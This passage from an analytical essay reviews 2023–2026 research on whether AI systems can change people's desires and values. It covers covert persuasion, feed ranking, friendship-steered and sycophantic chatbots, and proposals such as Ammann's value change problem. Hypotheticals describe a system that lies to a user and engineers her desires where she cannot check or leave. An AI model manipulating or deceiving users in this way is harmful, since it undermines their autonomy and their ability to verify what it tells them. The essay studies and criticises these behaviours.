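In the longest follow-up, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These trials measured opinions and feelings about politics, and a person can change their mind about a tax without changing what they want from life. Other trials in 2025 and 2026 measured desires more directly.

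### Persuasion in ordinary use

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

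The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point and the conversation by an estimated 21.

The covert assistant rarely had a chance to raise UBI. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When it did raise UBI, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

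A complete simulated environment wouldn't have to wait for a chance to raise a subject. To interest Ines in birds, it could have a heron land outside her window. This is a good reason not to treat 0.034 as an estimate of what such a system could do. But lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole result. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, and their opinions moved no further. A system that could raise a subject at will would still need each attempt to be effective.

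### What ranking a feed can do

People see social media feeds every day without anyone having to start an argument with them, yet several large experiments found that changing the feeds had no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments published in 2023, one that reduced content from politically like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts. Neither made attitudes less polarised.

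These experiments switched off an influence that people had already been exposed to for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect.

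The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. If so, the influence lasted partly because it had changed which evidence people later chose to see. A person can therefore stop using a system and still follow the sources it introduced. The Meta experiments were good tests of whether switching off a ranked feed reverses its effects, but they couldn't show that the feed had no effects to begin with.

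Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. Hostility towards the other party rose when people saw more of these posts and fell when they saw fewer.

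### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A complete simulated environment might only do more of what chatbots and feeds already do, and much of the evidence fits this view. In the 2026 trials against human experts, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from quantity, and nothing in these results suggests a new kind of power over people.

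The features in the table also vary by degree. A feed controls more of the competing evidence than an advertisement does, and a boarding school more than a feed. But a difference of degree can have unusual consequences once control is nearly complete.

Suppose the system falsely tells Ines that amateur orchestras no longer accept beginners, and that each independent source she meets has a 20% chance of exposing the error. Her chance of finding out is about 99% with twenty such sources, 67% with five, and zero with none. If her sister phones every Sunday, the system has to account for the chance that a remark about a local orchestra will start Ines asking questions. Without any outside contact, her questions wouldn't expose the error, because the system would supply all the answers.

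Complete control also undermines Susser and colleagues' test for hidden influence, which is whether a person could easily become aware of the influence by trying to understand it. Ines would try by searching for information, reading documents and talking to friends, but the system generates all of these, so it would control whether she could find out.

If engineered experience differs in kind from persuasion and media, the difference therefore most likely comes from combining control over competing evidence with control over whether a person can leave. Someone who can leave may later hear the other side, even if they hear only one now. A person who can't leave can at least learn what is happening if they have independent sources. Good teachers also adapt to a person and learn from their responses, so these methods make influence more effective without necessarily making it different in kind.

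Even a complete environment wouldn't give the system complete control at first, because Ines would bring her memories and habits of reasoning with her. She might notice, for example, that the orchestra story doesn't fit what a friend told her years ago. The system would have to work around this knowledge or wait for it to fade. The environment might therefore differ from ordinary media only in degree during a short stay, but in kind over twenty years.

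### The reply from education and upbringing

Parents control nearly everything a baby experiences, and the baby can't leave. Parents also learn from the baby's reactions and adapt to them, and most of their influence doesn't work through reasons, since a baby can't assess any. On every feature in the table, raising a baby is closer to the complete simulated environment than to an advertisement. If these features made influence unacceptable, nobody could acceptably raise a child.

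One answer is that parents lose control over their children as they grow up. Children go to school, make friends, read things their parents dislike, and eventually move out. Another is that good teaching helps pupils judge the teaching itself. A girl who learns how proofs work can find the mistake in her teacher's proof, but learning to love herons doesn't help Ines question the system that showed them to her.

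Neither answer separates all upbringing from all simulation. A closed community that corrects every doubt in its children fails on both counts, while a simulated environment could end after a month, allow outside phone calls and teach its user to recognize its methods. The reply therefore refutes the view that artificial experience is a special kind of influence simply because a system generates it. It is a weaker defense of an environment that its user can neither check nor leave, because people also object to upbringings like that.

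### Influence that no single system intends

So far, each case has had an identifiable source of influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could also change what people want through culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

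They compare culture to evolution. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and until now they have depended on people to do so. This gave people some protection, because useful practices, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them to thrive, while a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear along with it. If AI systems create, choose and pass on much of culture, a practice can spread because it is easy for those systems to produce and pass on, even if it does people no good.

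"Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023, is an early example. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that companies used to train later models. Unrelated models could then imitate it with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

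AI could also speed up this process. Suppose that 1% of people with a hobby keep simulated birds. Because the birds are easy to generate, many separate systems recommend them slightly more often, and each round of recommendations raises the ratio of bird-keepers to everyone else by 10%. After about 48 rounds, half of all hobbyists keep simulated birds. If a round takes a year, as it might when fashions spread by word of mouth, the shift takes nearly half a century, and people have time to notice and object. If a round takes a week, the shift takes about eleven months.

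AI systems would have influenced those people's desires, but no system would have manufactured them, because none selected the overall result. There would be no manipulator under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires someone who intends the influence. Each system would have a small incentive to recommend cheap hobbies, and an audit of any one of them might find only a mild preference for hobbies involving birds.

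Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on historical analogy and don't measure how far AI has changed anyone's values. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People can also guide culture deliberately through education, criticism and content moderation, though this takes time.

Giving up AI would be harder than switching off a chatbot. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it would lose touch with the people around them. Kulveit and colleagues think that some parts of culture might eventually be inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Even someone who managed without AI would pick up tastes from friends who used it.

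## 2025 and 2026: trials of chatbots' effects on what people want

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers studied chatbots' effects on more than political opinions. They had people talk to chatbots for between five minutes and four weeks, then asked what they wanted or valued. The researchers most often measured the desire for more conversation with AI. This is only one of the many things a system might lead people to want, but it fits Galbraith's complaint unusually well, because a chatbot that creates this desire can also satisfy it at very little cost.

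### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can diverge. A gambler may feel a stronger pull towards the casino each month while enjoying it less. On the view that a desire is a disposition to act, the gambler's desire has still grown.

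The distinction also affects what a system is rewarded for. A system scored on return visits can do well by making people want to use it more, even if they don't enjoy it more, while one scored on ratings has to keep people pleased, at least until they have rated it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether chatbots that behave like friends can make people want to use them more while liking them less. They ran two trials with a total of 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot.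 They also assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British policy debates, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

### One chatbot at five strengths

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test conversations, each with two replies. One was written to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had similar experiences. The other was formal and impersonal. Training on these pairs produced a list of numbers, *v*, known as a steering vector. Adding *v* to the activations at one layer made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made impersonal ones more likely.

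During the trials, the researchers added λ*v* to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B. The multiplier λ set the strength of the behaviour, and the five versions used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual.

Instructing the model to be friendly would have been easier, but a participant could then have told it to stop. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, even when the steering was stronger than in the trials. The scores of models that had only been instructed moved by about four points. Participants therefore probably got the version the researchers assigned them.

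The steering also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People who talked to the friendlier versions probably heard more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate their effects.

### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

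| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher | Fell in every group, and faster with friendlier versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose in every group, and faster with friendlier versions |
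| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end, allowing for earlier answers | Measured only before and after |

The first three rows are roughly about liking and the last two about wanting, so liking and wanting moved in different directions. But the drop in liking was small. Participants found the friendlier versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest of the narrowing between the friendlier and impersonal versions came from people growing to like the impersonal ones more. Participants still rated the friendlier versions slightly higher in the twentieth session. This looks more like novelty wearing off than like a gambler who no longer enjoys gambling.

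Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good. The rise may therefore partly reflect the end of the study rather than steadily growing attachment. The study's end doesn't explain why people with the friendlier versions were sadder, since everyone lost their chatbot at the same time.

Of these trials' results, the one on future companionship came closest to showing that a chatbot can produce a desire. People randomly assigned to a friendlier chatbot were afterwards more inclined to seek companionship from AI in general, not just from the chatbot they had used. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later used a companion app.

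Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour, at the end of the trials, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. They reported much more sadness than those who left at once, which suggests that the choice partly measured attachment. The rate was highest for a moderately friendly version, but it was also raised at the most impersonal end of the range, and the overall difference between friendly and impersonal versions was not significant. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two trials. These results are much weaker evidence of wanting than the questionnaire results.

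Over the month, liking fell while sadness at parting rose for 23% of participants. The friendlier versions led to this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used them. Among those who also discussed emotional subjects, it was one extra person in every 11, compared with people who discussed policy with an impersonal version. These figures ignore the size of each change, so someone whose liking barely fell and whose sadness barely rose is counted the same as someone with a serious problem.

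Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the trial was large enough to make a benefit of even 0.1 unlikely. Participants felt better immediately after talking to the friendlier versions, but this effect also shrank over the month. As Galbraith suggested could happen, people ended up wanting more of something that had not measurably helped them, though the friendliness had not measurably harmed them either.

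### Why ratings could lead to attachment

The effects were largest at a strength of 0.5. At full strength, people found the chatbot less appealing and became less attached to it, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed false. So a developer who wanted to make people dependent would not build the friendliest chatbot possible.

The same setting, 0.5, produced the most engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. A developer who trained a chatbot only to be engaging could therefore end up with the version that most increases the desire for AI company, without intending to. Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when friendliness is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from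 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28.

This would be an incentive to influence people only in a weak sense. Training would favour friendliness because it pleases people now. The later desire for company would result from the system's choices, but only as a side effect.

It is also uncertain how much of the change was in desire. Participants didn't find the friendlier versions more helpful, so they had apparently not discovered a more useful tool. But their views changed in other ways. Those with the friendlier versions came to see their chatbot as more like a friend, by 14.5 points on a scale from tool to friend, and became more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, by 4.9 points. If a man has always wanted the company of beings that can feel, and a month of friendly conversation convinces him that AI can feel, he may start to want its company even though his underlying desire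 hasn't changed.

Beliefs about one chatbot may also carry over to others. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions chat once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, their descriptions of it began to resemble their descriptions of their own companions. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study can't show what caused the change. It also measured how people saw the chatbot more than how much they wanted it.

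### Learning what AI can provide

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both beliefs and choices. In two of the experiments, participants recalled a significant emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of their answers. After a five-minute text conversation, participants said which kind of partner they would choose next time. The main analysis covers 944 people.

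Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice is path-dependent, meaning that people become more likely to choose whichever kind of partner they happened to get before.

About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had asked for one beforehand, and their overall preference hardly changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These comparisons are approximate because the questions before and after were worded slightly differently. Still, most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. The experiments had no group without a conversation, so they show that the two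 kinds of partner have different effects, but not that five minutes with an AI makes the average person want AI more.

Participants' beliefs changed in a way that fits this. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to a stranger rated human partners 1.2 points less judgemental than they had expected. Those who had talked to an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.1 points. People who had wanted a human but got an AI ended up rating its support as highly as those who preferred AI had rated it at the start.

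So these participants may have wanted to feel heard without being judged all along, and learned something about where to get that. Their new choice would then come from a new belief, as with the fluoride toothpaste. Some participants may have come to want an AI's company for its own sake, but the experiments can't distinguish them from the rest.

### Twenty-eight days of conversation

Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human, so more people could choose AI without fewer choosing humans.

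| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group's preferences hardly moved, which fits the claim in the paper's summary that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But the open-ended group moved towards AI almost as much as the personal group, although an automated classifier counted only about 10% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A few such conversations may be enough to shift preferences, or people who choose their own topics may come to like talking to a chatbot for other reasons.

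The fall in the number of people choosing a human is the more striking result because it suggests that one desire weakened as another grew. The fall was clearest in the personal group. In the open-ended group, it was not significantly larger than in the non-personal group.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group to show how preferences would have developed without AI. The analysis also includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the researchers excluded those who skipped too many tasks or surveys, or used the chatbot too little. The people who remained may have been easier to win over than the rest.

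Participants were also more likely to choose AI afterwards if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. The researchers did not vary these behaviours, so it is unclear whether they produced the preference. Someone who is already warming to a chatbot will probably confide in it more and get more sympathy in return.

As in the shorter experiments, the outcome was a stated choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people later sought support from different sources in daily life. If the shift came mainly from information, people who already discussed personal matters with chatbots should have moved less, because they had less to learn. Another test would have one group read other people's conversations with a chatbot and another group have their own. Reading would convey much of the same information, so any extra shift in the second group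 would be better evidence of a changed desire.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with people. They recruited 1,400 adults in the United States and analysed data from 1,364. One group had no chatbot. The others discussed personal dilemmas twelve times over three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be making a mistake, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

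Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. They were still more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for people with the affirming chatbot than for those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People with the affirming chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

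They did not spend less time with other people. The trial suggests that three weeks of agreement slightly changed how people felt about human company, but not how much of it they sought. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice in themselves. Even the time spent with others was self-reported.

The affirming chatbot seems to have lowered social satisfaction mainly by making people feel understood. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. This kind of analysis can't prove that the smaller gap caused the drop, because the researchers could not assign people to feel understood. But the explanation is plausible,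 since a friend who needs the whole story explained may seem like harder work after a chatbot that agrees at once and never gets tired.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot made participants expect that getting a close friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. That second result needn't mean that what they wanted from other people had changed, since someone who has just talked through a quarrel may not want to do it again so soon.

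When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People formed this preference within minutes. A company that gave users the style they asked for would be serving an existing desire, but doing so might shift their preference for advice from friends.

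Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks went on, whereas participants with the affirming and neutral chatbots in the American trial felt slightly more understood. The trials used different models, questions and schedules, and any of these could explain the difference. Until someone finds out which, it would be unwise to assume that every chatbot becomes less appealing over time.

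### Moral judgements and value priorities

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure changes in people's values, which are very different from a liking for chatbots. Their results seem to disagree at first. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts that lasted two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a shift that had disappeared by the next task.

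In the first study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They rated each act again after talking to a chatbot for five minutes. For half the acts, the chatbot had instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. For the other half, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

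In the second study, 200 adults in the United States advised strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots were instructed to help people think and never to recommend anything. The others read a fixed, AI-written text about the same considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled out a questionnaire about what mattered to them.

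| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the chatbot | To move a rating in a set direction | To help the person think, without recommending |
| Measure | How immoral a particular act is | The relative importance of broad values |
| Immediate shift | Up 1.25 points when arguing for strictness, down about 0.4 when arguing for leniency (nine-point scale) | 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal interests over social ones (six-point scale) |
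| Final test | The same acts, 14 to 16 days later | A new dilemma and new questions, minutes later |
| Shift at the final test | Still present | Close to zero |

The studies may disagree because their final tests differed. In Hong Kong, participants rated the same acts again, and seeing the manager and his relative may have reminded them of the chatbot's arguments. The Americans faced a different dilemma, without a chatbot, which may have brought other values to mind. Their shift might have returned if they had gone back to the earlier dilemma. The length of the follow-up can't explain the disagreement, because the Hong Kong shift was still present after two weeks, while the American one vanished within half an hour.

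Whether a chatbot is trying to persuade could also matter. A chatbot that argues for leniency gives a person reasons they can remember, whereas one that helps someone weigh a job offer may only draw their attention to career advancement for a while. Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish the values active during a particular judgement from a person's broader values, which generally change over years.

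The trials differ most in what they measured. Despite its title, the Hong Kong study measured how immoral people judged eight acts to be. Someone can decide that promoting a relative is less serious than they thought and still care about fairness as much as before. The researchers chose acts that people found only moderately immoral, so that ratings could move in either direction.

The lasting shift is also less certain than it looks. A person who rates an act 8 out of 9 may rate it 7 the next time because the first rating happened to be high, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this effect would count as successful persuasion. It doesn't explain the immediate shifts, because ratings of the comparison acts stayed the same over those few minutes. But two weeks later, ratings of the comparison acts that had started high had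 also fallen. Teng and colleagues reply that the persuaded ratings held steady after the conversation while the comparison ratings fell. That is consistent with lasting persuasion, but it also means the gap between the two sets of ratings was narrowing.

Their overall measure has a related problem. It counts any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive for the persuaded acts, while rises and falls cancel out for the comparison acts. At follow-up, the difference between the two was only just significant, with 45 people in the analysis. A larger study could solve this by choosing the direction at random for every act, so that chance movements would favour neither side.

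The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A chatbot with a goal can change how people judge a particular act, perhaps for a couple of weeks, and a conversation without one can briefly change which values people put first. Neither study shows a lasting change in people's broader values.

### Which of these changes was a desire

A rating of how immoral an act is expresses a judgement more than a want. Participants in the Hong Kong study also rated how severely the person in each scene should be punished, which is closer to what they wanted to happen. Those ratings changed less, and by the overall measure the effect had disappeared two weeks later. The one exception was a rise in punishment ratings at follow-up after the chatbot had argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues suggest that punishment ratings changed little because the chatbot had instructions only about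 immorality. If so, changing someone's judgement doesn't automatically change the wants one would expect to go with it.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings are indirect evidence, because a person can see that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it no more or less convincing than one that chats about cats.

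The questionnaire in the American study comes closer to measuring desires, since it asks people how much they resemble someone who cares about things such as success or helping others. Most of the shift came from people putting more weight on their own success and status, and their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may have contributed to the shift.

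The study's closest measure of behaviour was the advice participants wrote, which reused words and ideas from their own conversations. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift in values led participants to tell more strangers to take the job or made no difference to what they recommended.

All three chatbots moved people in a similar direction, although none had been instructed to. The conversations led those participants to briefly value some things more, but there is no sign that any system had selected those things.

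### A target chosen in advance

None of these trials tested a system that chose a desire and spent months producing it. Kirk and colleagues fixed each chatbot's friendliness for the whole month, and their chatbots did not learn from participants' reactions how to become more wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues fixed how much their chatbots agreed with participants. The Hong Kong chatbot had a target, but the target was a rating on a scale of immorality, and the chatbot had only five minutes for each act. A system that adjusted its behaviour to each person might be considerably better at producing desires, but most people's wants might also stop changing after the first few weeks.

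The longer trials also measured what people wanted only until the conversations ended, after three or four weeks, so they don't show whether those wants lasted. A want that fades within two weeks would matter much less than one that lasts for years. A follow-up six months later, with records of which services people had paid for and whom they had called, would be more informative than another questionnaire on the last day.

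A direct test would have to pick the target desire at random. Otherwise, the system might choose desires that people were about to develop anyway, and appear to have caused them. Researchers could recruit people who were equally indifferent to birdwatching, chess and pottery, and randomly assign each person one of the three as a target. For six months, a system would try to make that person want it. A month after the system stopped, everyone would receive a free Saturday and a voucher for any one of the three activities. If the system had no effect, about a third would choose their target by chance. If 60% did, the system would have changed the choices of about 40% of the people who would otherwise have picked something else.

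The researchers would still have to rule out the effect of new information. A woman who picks chess may have learned that there is a friendly club nearby and want only the company. The researchers could tell everyone the same facts about all three activities beforehand, and later ask her whether she would still play if the club closed.

An ethics committee might well approve such a trial for pottery, provided that participants agreed to have their tastes changed and could leave at any time. It would be much less likely to approve an attempt to make someone lose interest in their closest friend. If the trial worked on people who were indifferent to pottery, it would show that a system can give someone a new hobby. But Ines already loved the cello when the system began, and no trial has tested whether a system can replace a desire like that.

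## 2023 to 2026: proposals for telling acceptable change from unacceptable

A trial meant to make people love pottery would need their consent, and most people would probably think that consent made the change acceptable. Ines never agreed to lose interest in the cello. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to describe this difference in terms that developers could use. They all face the problem that defeated Frankfurt's account, which is that a system that can change what someone wants may also be able to change how that person judges the change.

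### The value change problem

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts from 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument and adds that the risks are already visible.

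Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it came about, not by whether the new value is good. This avoids having to decide whether to judge the result by the person's old values or their new ones.

Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully for weeks until he loves it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann proposes that the difference is self-determination. The man directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas the cult undermined the woman's ability to do so.

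In a third case, a recommender fills someone's feed with jazz videos until they become obsessed. Ammann finds this ambiguous because the person didn't set out to love jazz and the company's commercial interests shaped the feed, but nobody coerced them. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point for judging whether a change is legitimate, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

### Owen asks to love exercise

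Suppose a man named Owen has always hated exercise and wishes he didn't. He asks a system that generates much of his daily experience to make him love exercise. For 40 weeks the system designs his workouts, ends each one just before he tires of it, and supplies simulated companions who share his sense of humour. By the end he runs four times a week and looks forward to it. He then reads a full account of what the system did and is delighted.

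Owen seems to pass Ammann's test. He chose the goal, much as the jazz listener did, and could have cancelled at any time. His love of exercise resulted from the system's inputs, but the system did not manufacture it, because he chose it himself.

But Owen chose only to love exercise, and left the kind of exercise open. Suppose he would have enjoyed a local football club just as much, and the system steered him towards running through generated landscapes because that was cheaper to supply. His desire for this particular kind of exercise is manufactured, and his consent to loving exercise doesn't obviously cover it.

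It is also unclear what being able to stop requires. In week 30 the cancel button still works, but Owen no longer wants to press it. That is no objection if he has simply found something he enjoys. But if the system noticed each doubt and adjusted the next workout to remove it, the button gave him less control than it seemed to.

### Hard cases for self-determination

Readers who replied to Ammann's posts suggested cases that are difficult to classify. An iron bar through the skull can change someone's personality, and nobody would call that change legitimate. One reader wondered whether the problem is physical interference with the brain, but antidepressants also interfere with it physically, and many people are glad they took them. Perhaps the difference is that patients take antidepressants voluntarily. Yet a patient might voluntarily take a drug that unexpectedly causes schizophrenia,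 which they would not have agreed to.

Requiring people to approve the predictable result would deal with the unlucky patient, but not with a series of small changes. The same reader described Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next. Similarly, if Owen starts at three hours of exercise a week and agrees every month to 15% more, he will be doing about 16 hours a week after a year. He will have agreed to every increase, but he would have refused 16 hours at the start.

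Owen could set a limit on his exercise in advance, but he would be choosing it while he still hated exercise, and it would bind him after he came to love it. A compromise would let him raise the limit only after a few weeks away from the system, although this assumes he has somewhere else to go.

Another reader imagined a change that is dangerous to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. Such a change might be acceptable, even though the person can't correct its course, if they would endorse it both now and after long reflection. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but doubts that each person has a single reflective self whose verdict anyone could consult. Ammann also accepts that insisting on legitimacy could mean refusing to press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Legitimacy seems worth that loss when the system understands the outcome much better than the person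 does, because the person then has no good way to check what the system promises.

One reader raised the more basic objection that people's deepest values should never change, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in the means to them. On this view, Owen always valued his health and has found a pleasant way to pursue it. But the reader conceded that people don't separate their deepest values from the rest very well. A developer would still have to decide which of Owen's wants were deepest values and which were means to them.

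### When a system holds people back

Ammann's problem has another half, which is that a system can also do harm by keeping people as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this with a user whose values are *V*, an assistant whose record of those values is *M*, and circumstances in which the values *E* would serve the user best. Leaving out chance and the influence of friends, each step of the model is:

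- *V* moves by α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*), so the assistant pulls the user towards its record while experience pulls the user towards *E*.
- *M* moves by λ(*V* − *M*), so the record gradually catches up with the user.

Suppose a woman retires, and her new life would go better if she cared less about status and more about friends. Her old values are at 0, the better-suited ones are at 10, and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, she reaches 6.5 after ten steps. With an assistant that pulls strongly (α = 0.4) and updates slowly (λ = 0.05), she reaches only 2.4.

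She would eventually reach 10 if nothing else changed. But if her circumstances kept changing at a steady rate, the equations imply that she would end up 1 + α/λ times as far behind as she would without the assistant, or nine times with these numbers. She might not notice, because in the model people's trust depends on how well the assistant matches their values, not on how well those values suit their lives. An assistant that closed half the gap at every step would reduce the figure to 1.8, but it would also quickly adopt any desire that another system had manufactured.

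Ammann describes a subtler way to hold people back, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on "value collapse". Once people measure something they care about, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. If Owen's system measured his love of exercise by weekly distance, he might come to care about distance and forget that he had wanted the energy to play with his children.

### Asking people how they want to be influenced

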